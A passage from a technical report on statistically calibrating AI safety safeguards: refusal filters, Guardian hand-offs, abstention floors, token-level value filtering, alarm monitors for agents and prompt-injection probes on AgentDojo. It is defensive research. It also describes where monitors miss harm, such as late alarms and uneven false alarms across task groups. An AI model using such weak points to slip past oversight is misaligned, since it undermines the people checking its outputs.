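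The correction mattered in a simulation with 20 calibration examples, two filters and rare but very large costs. Both budgets were 0.23.

| Version | Average cost, filter A | Average cost, filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.243 | 0.665 |
| Corrected | 0.085 | 0 |

Filter B's cost could reach 90, so the added term alone was 90/21, or about 4.3, far above the budget. The corrected version met the budget by switching filter B off.

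On PKU-SafeRLHF, both versions also achieved a lower final cost than Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction. The comparison somewhat favours MultiRisk, because Learn then Test gives a high-probability guarantee and the researchers tightened its budgets to make it comparable. With δ = 5%, their formula reduces a budget of 10% of the maximum cost to about 5.3%. Joshi and colleagues also point out that Pareto Testing can't discard any combinations here, because changing any cut-off improves one cost and worsens another.

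MultiRisk's budgets limit the cost of intervening, not missed harm, so switching off every filter meets all the budgets while letting through every harmful reply. They don't quite limit false interventions either, because a justified refusal has the same cost as an unjustified one with the same reward-model score. In this experiment, the final cost measured how unhelpful the delivered replies were, not how harmful. A developer who also needs a limit on missed harm has to count the harmful replies that pass the whole chain, and can test that count with the combined p-value.

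### Handing requests to a safer model

A safeguard can also pass difficult requests to a more cautious system. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) calibrates when a helpful "Primary" model should hand the choice to a safer "Guardian", which can be another model or a person.

The Primary scores every possible reply, and the system keeps those that score within λ of the best one. If only one remains, the user receives it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among them. With two replies scored 0.80 and 0.45, the Primary decides at λ = 0.3, and the Guardian decides at λ = 0.5.

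The loss is the highest Guardian score among all the replies minus the highest Guardian score among those the system kept. Raising λ keeps more replies, so it never increases the loss, and ordinary conformal risk control can therefore choose λ.

Overman and Bayati tested this on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF where helpfulness and safety conflicted, each with two candidate replies. GPT-4.1 scored the replies on helpfulness alone, and the Guardian picked the one that human annotators had rated less severe. The loss was the excess severity of the chosen reply on a scale from 0 to 3, so α = 0.30 means 0.30 points of severity, not 30% of replies.

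| Policy | More helpful reply chosen | Average excess severity | Choices handed to Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.50 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 35.6% |
| α = 0.30 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 71.7% |
| α = 0.10 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 91.8% |
| Guardian only | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

*Averages over 30 random splits, each with 500 calibration and 500 test prompts.*

The average severity stayed within every limit, but the more helpful reply was chosen only 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points more often than it would have been by handing over requests at random at the same severity. GPT-4.1's score gap seems to be a weak guide to which replies are dangerous, which is unsurprising since the model was instructed to ignore safety.

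The method cut costs more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A small model answered 55.9% correctly and a large one 83.3%. When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 10 percentage points, the two models combined answered 76.6% correctly at about two thirds of the large model's cost.

The guarantee compares the system with its Guardian, so it doesn't count harm that the Guardian would also have allowed. In the safety experiment, the Guardian had human severity labels for the replies it was judging, which a live system would lack. The experiments covered only choices among prepared replies. In longer chains of models, separate checks at each stage must combine to enforce a limit on the whole system, a problem that *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses.

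### The least a system must withhold

Sometimes a limit is out of reach unless the system withholds many replies. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the average loss if the system delivers every reply, M the highest possible loss, and α the limit on the average loss among delivered replies. If the system delivers a share p of its replies:

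1. Delivered replies contribute at most αp to the overall average loss.
2. Withheld replies contribute at most M(1 − p), because none has a loss above M.
3. The two contributions add up to μ, so μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p).

Rearranging gives the abstention floor:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(M − α)

If a model is wrong 20% of the time and the limit is 5%, then μ = 0.20, α = 0.05 and M = 1. The floor on the share of replies withheld is 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8%. Out of 1,000 replies, 200 are wrong, and withholding 158 of those leaves 42 errors among 842 delivered replies, just under 5%. Withholding only 157 would leave slightly more than 5%, whatever threshold or statistical bound is used.

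The system can reach the floor only if its score picks out only wrong replies. If half of the withheld replies are correct, the system has to withhold a third of all replies to meet the same limit. That includes about 167 of the 800 correct replies, a false-intervention rate of 21%. To keep false interventions to 5% as well, the system could withhold at most 40 correct replies, and at least 80% of the replies it withheld would have to be wrong.

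Kotte divides the share of replies withheld into the floor and two gaps. One gap arises when losses are partial, because withholding a half-wrong reply removes less error than withholding a completely wrong one. The other arises when the score ranks replies badly, and a better score shrinks only this gap. Reducing the floor requires a more accurate model or a looser limit.

The experiments covered six open models and eight datasets. When extracting names from news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 24%, so it would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% limit. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42% and would have to withhold at least 35.6%. Kotte also combined several confidence scores into one, which ranked outputs better in 23 of 34 cases. However, the average improvement was tiny, and the combined score certified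 nothing that a single score hadn't already certified.

The floor applies to errors among delivered replies, so it doesn't require the assistant to abstain when harmful replies are already rarer than the limit. A 5% limit on missed harm still requires the assistant to refuse at least 95% of harmful requests, however rare they are.

### When no setting passes

A calibration procedure may find no acceptable setting. In that case, the algorithm in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) returns "NULL". Its theorem still holds, because the guarantee applies only to thresholds that the algorithm returns.

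If the only limit is on missed harm, the developer can meet it by refusing everything. If there is also a limit on false interventions, refusing everything breaks that limit, and switching the safeguard off usually breaks the limit on missed harm. The developer should decide before calibration which limit takes priority, or keep the system out of use until a setting meets both limits.

The developer can use the failed candidates' miss counts to decide what to try next. With a 5% limit and 500 harmful prompts, a coefficient with 18 misses (3.6%) narrowly fails a single test at δ = 5%. It might pass with a larger sample. If every candidate has 30 or more misses, they will probably fail on a larger sample too, and the developer needs a better score or a better model. A new test should use fresh prompts and a sample size fixed in advance, because adding prompts until something passes gives an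 unsafe setting repeated chances to pass.

Another remedy is to add an outcome between allowing and refusing. In the study of face photos, the system could ask for a new photo in doubtful cases. With this option, one rule wrongly flagged 1.5% of acceptable photos and asked for a retake in 7.3% of cases, while a conformal method wrongly flagged 3.9% and asked for a retake in 10.4%. Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers counted errors, because an acceptable photo sent for a retake didn't count as wrongly flagged. For the same reason, a developer who sends doubtful requests to human reviewers should set a separate limit on how many safe users have to wait.

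Review is worth paying for when it costs less than the errors it prevents. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even cost per review, which is the saving in error costs divided by the number of cases reviewed. If reviewing 100 of 1,000 requests cuts the cost of errors from $800 to $300, review saves money as long as it costs less than $5 per reviewed request.

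The developer can also relax a limit, but raising α until a setting passes on the same data would invalidate the original test. Unless the developer used a bound that allows for choosing α afterwards, they need a separate calibration set to test the new limit. They should tell users about the change, because raising the limit on missed harm from 5% to 8% lets the assistant help with up to 30 more of every 1,000 harmful requests.

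## Interventions that act while the model is generating

A safeguard that works during generation may make a decision after every token, or after every step of an agent's task, while one that screens the finished reply makes only one. Each additional decision is another chance to interrupt a safe response, so the error limit for a safeguard that works during generation has to cover the whole response.

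### What an error rate counts

Suppose a filter checks a safe response 100 times, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

Real checks are rarely independent, because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has an error rate of p, the chance of at least one error in n checks can be anywhere from p to np. With 100 checks at 1% each, that chance could be anywhere from 1% to 100% per response. More data on single checks can't narrow that range, so the developer has to count errors on whole responses.

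False alarms also add up across responses. The table describes one safeguard that interrupts 0.1% of safe responses.

| Unit | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| One token, in a response of 500 tokens | 0.0002% |
| One response | 0.1% |
| A conversation of 10 responses | 1% |
| A user who receives 500 responses a year | 39% |

*Invented rates, assuming independent errors.*

The unit for a false-alarm limit depends on what a false alarm does. The developer should count conversations if a false alarm ends the conversation, and users if it can suspend an account.

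Adding checks reduces missed harm. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a harmful response, 20 independent checks have an 88% chance of catching it. Checking more often at the same cut-off therefore has much the same effect as raising λ.

To calibrate such a safeguard, the developer can use the most suspicious score that each response reaches as the score for the whole response. The rules for a single cut-off then apply, with each response counting as one calibration example, so a thousand tokens from ten responses provide only ten examples.

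### Filtering tokens by the chance of a safe ending

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter individual tokens and derive a limit for the whole response. Their method relies on a value function:

V_t = the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the first t tokens, if the unmodified model writes the rest

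The filter uses the model's chance of finishing with a safe answer, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Before the first token, this chance is p. The filter allows a token only if the chance after adding it is at least c. A higher c makes the intervention stronger, so c is the strength setting.

The model draws a token as usual and keeps it if its value is high enough. Otherwise it draws again, so the response matches what the model would have written without the intervention until the first rejection. This method changes the next-token probabilities less than any other way of avoiding low-value tokens, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

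Suppose the model is choosing among three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which lead to values of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.20. The current value is their weighted average, 0.80. With c = 0.3, the filter removes the third token because its value is below c, and the weighted average of the other two is 0.87. Removing values below c from an average that is at least c can only raise the average. Einbinder and colleagues use this fact to prove that, with an exact value function, the filter never lowers the chance of a safe response to any prompt.

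### Why the number of tokens doesn't matter

A false intervention occurs when the model's own response would have been safe but its value dips below c during generation. The proof bounds how often this happens using the safe responses to one prompt.

1. Let S_t = (1 − V_t)/V_t × p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, this ratio is the probability of the first t tokens among the model's unsafe responses, divided by their probability among its safe ones. It starts at 1.
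2. Among safe responses, the expected value of S after the next token equals its current value. Each possible token multiplies S by its probability in unsafe responses divided by its probability in safe ones. Weighting these multipliers by the probabilities in safe responses leaves the probabilities in unsafe responses, which add up to 1. A process with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.
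3. Ville's inequality states that a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has a chance of at most 1/k of ever reaching k. A gambler who brings one dollar to a fair game and can't borrow will reach $20 at most one time in twenty. Otherwise, quitting at $20 would be profitable on average.
4. The value falls below c exactly when S_t rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p). The chance that this ever happens is therefore at most c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

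Averaging over prompts gives the bound:

false-intervention rate ≤ c/(1 − c) · E[(1 − p)/p]

where the expectation E runs over safe responses. If p = 0.9 for every prompt and c = 0.3, S would have to exceed (0.7/0.3) × (0.9/0.1) = 21, so the filter disturbs at most 1/21, or 4.8%, of safe responses. The limit is the same for a response of 50 tokens and one of 5,000.

The expectation is over safe responses, so each prompt counts in proportion to p. It therefore simplifies to the model's overall share of unsafe responses divided by its overall share of safe ones. If half the prompts have p = 0.99 and half have p = 0.5, the bound at c = 0.3 is 14.7% overall, but 0.4% for the easy prompts and 43% for the borderline ones. People who ask about sensitive subjects could thus receive nearly all the false interventions.

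With an exact value function, every response the filter produces also has a probability of at least c of being safe. The settings that protect safe responses limit harm only weakly, since c = 0.3 allows up to 70% of responses to be unsafe. Guaranteeing 95% safe responses this way would require c = 0.95, but the bound on false interventions for p = 0.9 is then 211%, which is uninformative because the rate cannot exceed 100%.

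### Calibrating an estimated value function

Nobody knows the exact value function, so Einbinder and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate it from the model's activations. On average, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points. With such an estimate, S_t is no longer a true ratio of probabilities and its average can drift upwards, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply. In the worst case, random dips in the estimate after each token would interrupt most long responses.

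Conformal risk control restores the guarantee. The method has the unmodified model answer new prompts and records the lowest estimated value that each safe response reaches. A cut-off c would interrupt exactly those responses whose lowest value is below c. The method then chooses the highest c that the conformal formula allows. With 860 safe responses and a 5% limit, up to 42 may have a lowest value below the cut-off.

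This works for any estimator because it counts what the estimator does on whole responses. A poor estimator requires a lower c, which weakens the filter. The guarantee holds on average and requires new safe responses to be exchangeable with the calibration responses.

A developer can calibrate every value of c in one pass over the stored responses, because calibration only counts how often the filter would interrupt existing text. Measuring the harm that remains after filtering requires generating new responses at each c. That harm does not necessarily rise or fall steadily as c increases, so a developer who wants to limit it needs a method such as Learn then Test.

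### How much safer the filtered responses were

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on small open models such as Mistral 7B, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and two similar collections, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. The false-intervention rate stayed close to its limit throughout. The table shows how many responses the filter left unchanged and how many a judge model rated safe.

| Limit α on false interventions | HH-RLHF: unchanged | HH-RLHF: safe | BeaverTails: unchanged | BeaverTails: safe |
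|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 84% | 100% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 69% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 48% | 90% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 31% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 15% | 95% |

*The safety rates have standard errors of about one to three percentage points.*

With a 5% limit, the filter produced no measurable gain in safety on either collection, even though it changed about one response in six. At most about 4 in 100 responses were safe ones that the filter changed, so most of the responses it changed must have been unsafe to begin with. On these figures, the filter intervened in roughly three quarters of the unsafe responses, but the new text was often unsafe too, probably because a filter with a low c accepts any continuation whose estimated value is just above c. At such a tight limit, a developer might do better to have the model refuse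 once the value falls below c than to let it continue.

The researchers compared the filter with three other methods that used the same value estimates. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), ARGS adds a weighted value to that probability, and CARDS rejects tokens at random according to a target that rises as the response gets longer. All three changed every response. For a given level of safety, the filtered responses stayed closer to the unmodified model's. They were about as helpful as the other methods' responses or more helpful, except on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the filter had no advantage.

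The filter was also more robust to errors in the value estimates. With random noise added to the estimates, it kept more responses safe than controlled decoding did in 14 of 15 comparisons. An error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the cut-off, whereas under controlled decoding it changes every probability.

The same judge model labelled the training data for the value estimator and rated the final responses, so the reported gains may partly reflect learning to score well with that judge. The judge's labels differed from the researchers' on 24 of 280 examples, which is too many to certify a low rate of missed harm.

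The guarantee does not limit missed harm or how bad a false intervention can be. In one published example, the unmodified model declined to help with making a firebomb, but the filtered response went on to describe one. Even an exact value function improves only the chance of a safe response, so it can't rule out such reversals.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

A monitor doesn't rewrite the response. It raises an alarm, after which the system can stop the model, run a stronger check or call a person. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate a simple version. After each token, reasoning step or conversational turn, a verifier model gives the work so far a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score below λ. The two losses are:

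- false alarm: 1 if any step of a safe response scores below λ, and 0 otherwise;
- missed detection: 1 if no step of an unsafe response scores below λ, and 0 otherwise.

A response with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 triggers an alarm at any λ above 0.4, its lowest score. Both losses depend only on the lowest score, so each moves in one direction as λ rises. The developer can therefore use the rules for a single cut-off to limit either error, on average or with high probability.

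Schirmer and colleagues compared these monitors with *E-valuator* (2025), which applies Ville's inequality to verifier scores. It estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. A second version, designed to catch more failures, uses a threshold that is usually less strict, set from the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs. Its guarantee holds only with high probability over those runs.

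The main test used solutions that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B wrote for mathematical problems. Claude solved 90% of the problems and Mistral solved 26%. With the theoretical alarm level, *E-valuator* exceeded both the 5% and the 10% limit on false alarms for Mistral, so the bound can fail in practice when the ratio is estimated. The other monitors stayed within their limits. *E-valuator* tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later. The simple monitors raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, on average.

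The quality of the verifier made a large difference on harmful text. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the simple monitors used a verifier trained for this task on the same data set and caught nearly all harmful responses. The general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The FineHarm result probably overstates how well a monitor would catch unfamiliar kinds of harm.

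Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on missed detections only on mathematics. The monitors met it, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially on Claude's solutions. The researchers link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but that share can't directly change the false alarm rate, which is counted only among correct solutions. Claude's mistakes may look more like correct work to the verifier. Claude also produces fewer wrong solutions to calibrate on, which makes the threshold more cautious.

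Neither loss depends on when the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that flags a harmful answer only at the answer's last token has a loss of 0, even if the user has already read the rest. A developer who shows text as the model writes it should either hold some of it back or count a response as missed if the alarm comes after the first harmful step.

### Alarms for agents

The choice of unit matters even more for agents, which take many steps in a task and may retry the whole task. Gao examined whether probes that rank cases well also work as alarms. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. It is 1 for a probe that ranks perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses.

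Gao set each threshold with a high-probability guarantee (δ = 5%), using one calibration example per independent unit. The table gives the results for probes that read only activations.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC | False alarms at 5% limit | Cases caught at 5% limit | False alarms at 10% limit | Cases caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
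| The model will refuse | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| A web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in a tool's output to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Gao ran each case ten times, counting a false alarm if the monitor flagged any safe attempt and a catch if it flagged any unsafe one. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, yet at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that raise too many false alarms to be usable.

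At the 10% limit, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases. Gao calculates a 0.17% probability of a result this bad if the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one population. The two sets therefore probably differed, even though both came from the same benchmark. But cases that share a user task may resemble each other, and the calculation would then overstate the evidence for a difference.

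Gao also tested a monitor that used the visible text instead of activations and recalibrated it for different numbers of attempts. At the 10% limit, its false-alarm rate was 9% with one attempt per case, 13% with three, 12% with five and 20% with ten. With one attempt, the share of unsafe cases it caught ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten runs Gao used. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the threshold when they change the retry policy.

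These tests also let every attempt finish before counting alarms. If the real system stops at the first alarm, later attempts never happen, so the developer needs to calibrate and test the stopping policy separately.

Gao set no threshold for the web agent because it had too few independent tasks. The test runs contained 2,237 scored actions but only 28 task templates with a safe run, and the calibration set had only 23 such templates. The high-probability rule needs at least 29 such templates for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit, so collecting more steps from the same tasks would not have helped.

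Even when the overall false-alarm rate is within the limit, most of the false alarms can fall on one kind of work. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor on AgentDojo had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack. These figures are based on only two false alarms, so they are a reason to check each group but not a reliable estimate for Slack.

### Capping how far a model departs from a safe one

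A developer may have a cautious model that already meets the limit on harm and a more helpful one that may not. Prinster and colleagues mix the two by capping how much more likely the new model can make any response. They call a model's probabilities for its possible responses its policy, and define the mixed policy as

π_β(response) ∝ min(π_new(response), β · π_safe(response))

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β is a stronger intervention, so in this report's terms λ could be 1/β.

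| Response | Safe model | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70% | 40% | 17% | 10% |
| General answer | 25% | 50% | 67% | 40% |
| Detailed answer | 5% | 10% | 17% | 50% |

*Invented probabilities, rounded, for illustration only.*

The system can avoid computing the rescaled probabilities by drawing a response from the new model and accepting it with probability min(1, β · π_safe/π_new), drawing again after each rejection. At β = 2 in the example, it accepts 60% of draws. When β is small, drawing candidates from the safe model is more efficient.

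Calibration uses labelled responses from the safe model, so the developer doesn't have to deploy the riskier model to collect data. To estimate the harm at a given β, the method weights each response by its probability under the mixed policy divided by its probability under the safe model. At β = 2, each detailed answer counts about 3.3 times and each refusal about 0.24 times. If detailed answers cause most of the harm, a few of them can dominate the estimate.

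The method also reserves weight for an unseen response with the largest possible loss. It starts at the smallest β and stops before the estimate first exceeds α, just as the generalised rule searches from the safe end. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example replaces another. With B = 1, α = 5% and ε = 2%, the limit is 6.9%.

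This guarantee covers losses of 0 or 1, which the generalised rule does not, because β changes the probabilities of responses but not their losses. Those probabilities always change smoothly, since raising β by 1% can change any of them by only about 1%.

The guarantee assumes that the safe model meets the limit, that the mix of prompts stays the same, and that the weights are exact. Exact weights take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in their experiments.

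Their medical question-answering experiment tested only the generalised rule and didn't mix any models. They tested the cap on other tasks. In one, an algorithm chose which data to learn from, and the cap kept violations of an artificial constraint to the 20% limit on three data sets. In another, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design problem. Without the cap, the share of proposals that broke the problem's rules eventually exceeded 80%. The cap controlled that rate. With limits above 60%, which are far looser than a chat assistant would need, the model also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

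Long replies may be the main obstacle to using the cap on a chat assistant, because small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over the length of a reply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the new model, the whole reply is about 17,000 times more likely. A moderate β would reject nearly all the new model's long replies, while a β large enough to accept them might provide little protection. The sequences in the molecular design test were only 32 tokens long.

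## Designing the validation data

Every guarantee so far assumes that the calibration examples are correctly labelled, new to the safeguard and, for the high-probability rules, independent of each other. Developers can easily break these assumptions by accident when they build, tune and test a safeguard on overlapping prompts, write hundreds of prompts from a few templates, or let another model supply the labels. The measured error rate may look fine in each case, so developers have to prevent these faults when collecting the data.

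### Four sets of examples

To calibrate a steering coefficient or a probe's threshold, a developer can divide the labelled examples into four sets and use each for one step:

1. Building: compute the steering vector or train the probe.
2. Selection: choose the layer, the candidate settings and the order in which to test them.
3. Calibration: test the candidates against the error limit and choose one.
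4. Confirmation: measure the chosen setting once.

With 1,000 harmful prompts, the sets might contain 100, 200, 500 and 200. A steering vector needs few examples; each of the eleven refusal vectors for Gemma came from 32 prompts of each kind. The calibration set is the largest because the margin for sampling error shrinks as the set grows. For a 5% limit with δ = 5%, the binomial rule allows 16 misses in 500 prompts (3.2%) but only 4 in 200 (2%).

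| Sets that share examples | What the developer loses |
|---|---|
| Building and calibration | Both kinds of guarantee. The probe has already learned these labels, so it does better on them than on live requests. |
| Selection and calibration | The protection against lucky passes. A layer or test order that looked good on these examples favours settings that suit them by chance. |
| Calibration and confirmation | The independent check. The guarantee still holds, but the confirmed error rate is too low on average. |
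| Building and selection | No guarantee. The developer may pick a worse layer, and clean calibration data will expose it. |

Confirmation can catch mistakes in the procedure. If a setting's true risk is 5%, it would miss 16 or more of the 200 confirmation prompts less than one time in twenty, so a count that high suggests a bug or a mismatch between the sets. To measure error rates, the developer should count the decisions made at the exact threshold. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, recomputed 21 published operating points for a text filter and found that the software had interpolated between neighbouring thresholds. For one version, the software reported a false-intervention rate of 50%, while a direct count gave 1.5%.

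Calibration data become less reliable when a developer reuses them for new versions of a safeguard, because each test is another chance for an unsafe version to pass by luck. For ten versions, the developer can correct for this by dividing δ by ten, which lowers the number of misses allowed in 500 prompts from 16 to 12. Correcting for the number of tests works only if the developer learns nothing from each test except that the version failed. If the developer reads the missed prompts and retrains the probe to catch them, those prompts become part of the building set, and the next version needs new calibration prompts.

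### A worked case: steering within a budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed a similar plan for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and hallucination. Raj aimed to shift each behaviour as far as possible while the model lost at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of accuracy on general tests.

Raj used separate data for each behaviour. For refusal, Raj used 275 pairs of contrasting answers to build the vector, 92 to choose the layer and measure the effect of each coefficient, and 91 for the final test. To choose the layer, Raj first tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1. Raj then tested nine coefficients from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around the best one, and kept the layer with the largest shifts in both directions.

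At that layer, Raj ran about 1,500 questions from each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which are benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. A coefficient was acceptable if a 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three. Raj froze the acceptable coefficient that shifted behaviour the most, tested it on new behavioural examples and new benchmark questions, and did not choose another if it failed.

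Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering make 56 cases for each budget. Where no useful coefficient was acceptable, the procedure left the model unsteered.

| Accuracy budget | Cases with steering (of 56) | Passed both held-out tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The average shift in behaviour was almost the same in both datasets, with the probability of the intended answer moving by 0.125 in the validation data and 0.124 in the test data. Most failures were on the benchmarks. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 coefficients still shifted the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

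A model can fail a benchmark test even if it lost no more accuracy than the budget allowed. Suppose steering turns 2% of answers from right to wrong and another 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but on 1,500 questions the 95% interval extends about one point on either side of the observed change. This setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time on a single benchmark. Raj also warns that conservative bounds may partly explain the low survival at 1 point.

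The acceptance rule is still weaker than Learn then Test. Raj computed the bounds with the bootstrap, which makes them only approximately correct in finite samples. Each bound also covers a single coefficient, but Raj chose among four nonzero coefficients in each direction. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong can reach 20%. The procedure then picks the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect, which is often the strongest and so the most likely to have passed by luck. Requiring all three benchmarks to pass doesn't add to this problem, for the same reason that testing two limits at once doesn't require dividing δ.

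To get an exact guarantee, a developer could count the questions that the model answers correctly without steering but incorrectly with it, and apply the binomial rule to that count. With 1,500 questions, a 3% limit and δ = 5%, a developer testing a single coefficient could accept up to 33 such questions. This test is stricter than Raj's budget because it doesn't offset these errors with answers that steering corrects.

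The budget covered only the three benchmarks. Raj tested the settings chosen for the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear drop, partly because each test had just 64 problems. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

Some effects also vanished when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. A judge model rated how strongly the replies refused, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.62 without steering and 2.51 with steering towards refusal. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered. There were only 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, so the small drop in refusal may be noise. But a developer who calibrates on two-choice questions can't assume the result applies to real replies.

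### What a clean test shows about rare harm

If a safeguard makes no errors on n independent examples, its true error rate could still be about 3/n. The formula for the smallest usable calibration set gives this 95% upper bound, R:

(1 − R)^n = 0.05, so R ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred examples with no errors support an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, and a bound of 0.01% requires 30,000 examples with no errors. With one error the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two errors to about 6.3/n.

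These bounds matter when a laboratory reports very few successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They recorded one in about 198,000 attempts against their final system (5 per million) and 13 in 695,000 against the older one (19 per million). With one success, the upper bound for the final system is about 24 per million, which is higher than the older system's rate. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one success or none about 12% of the time. The final system may well be more robust, but this count alone is modest evidence for it.

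A developer can certify a very low rate of harm with fewer labels by separately bounding how often requests are harmful and how often the safeguard misses them. Suppose the developer wants to show that the assistant gives harmful help in at most 1 of every 20,000 requests, with a total failure probability of 10%. Testing this directly would take about 46,000 random requests with no harmful replies. With separate bounds, a random sample of 2,995 requests with no harmful ones shows that at most 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and 59 harmful requests with no misses show that the safeguard misses at most 5%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 20,000. This method works only if the 59 collected requests resemble the harmful requests that users send.

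### Prompts from the same template or conversation

Near-copies of a prompt add much less evidence than new prompts do. Xiao tested a filter that flags an agent's email when it closely resembles the emails the agent has retrieved, because the resemblance may mean the agent is passing on a planted instruction. For calibration, Xiao used only legitimate replies, generating 192 with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, from 24 request templates with eight source emails per template.

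The calibrated threshold flagged none of the 192 replies from either model. If those replies were independent, the false-intervention rate would be at most about 1.5%. But on 192 replies from each model, drawn from 24 new templates, the filter flagged 15 of Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%). If the templates are treated as the independent units, a clean result on 24 of them rules out only rates above 11.7%, which is consistent with Luna's result but not Sol's. The new source emails also had different formats, and Xiao can't separate the effect of the formats from that of the templates. In an earlier test, the calibration and test replies shared templates and the calibrated filter raised no false alarms, so sharing templates can hide the problem completely.

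Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of examples per cluster and ρ is the correlation between two examples in the same cluster. At the filter's default threshold, Xiao estimated Luna's false-intervention rate at 36%. Resampling whole templates gave a 95% interval from 22% to 52%, whereas treating the replies as independent would give about 30% to 43%. The wider interval is what about 40 independent replies would produce, which implies that ρ is about 0.5. This somewhat overstates the effect of shared templates, because Xiao's resampling also let the mix of tasks vary.

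The formula corrects an error bar but doesn't restore an exact guarantee. To get one, the developer can draw one example at random from each template, conversation or user and apply the binomial rule to those examples, or can use the average loss in each cluster as one graded loss. Both options give every cluster equal weight, so a user who sends a thousand requests counts no more than one who sends three.

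Each cluster should also stay in a single set. If half of a conversation is used to build a probe and the other half to calibrate it, the probe has in effect been fitted to the calibration data. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by testing their classifiers only on attacks by people who had contributed no attacks to the training data.

### Sources of prompts

Benchmarks come with labels, but their mix of topics reflects their creators' choices, and a safeguard may have been trained on them. Red-team sets contain harder attacks, but they reflect one team's mix of attacks, usually aimed at an earlier version of the system, so the error rate on them is a poor estimate of the share of real attacks that get through. Samples of live traffic are the best data for checking a limit on false interventions, but they usually contain too few harmful requests to check a limit on missed harm.

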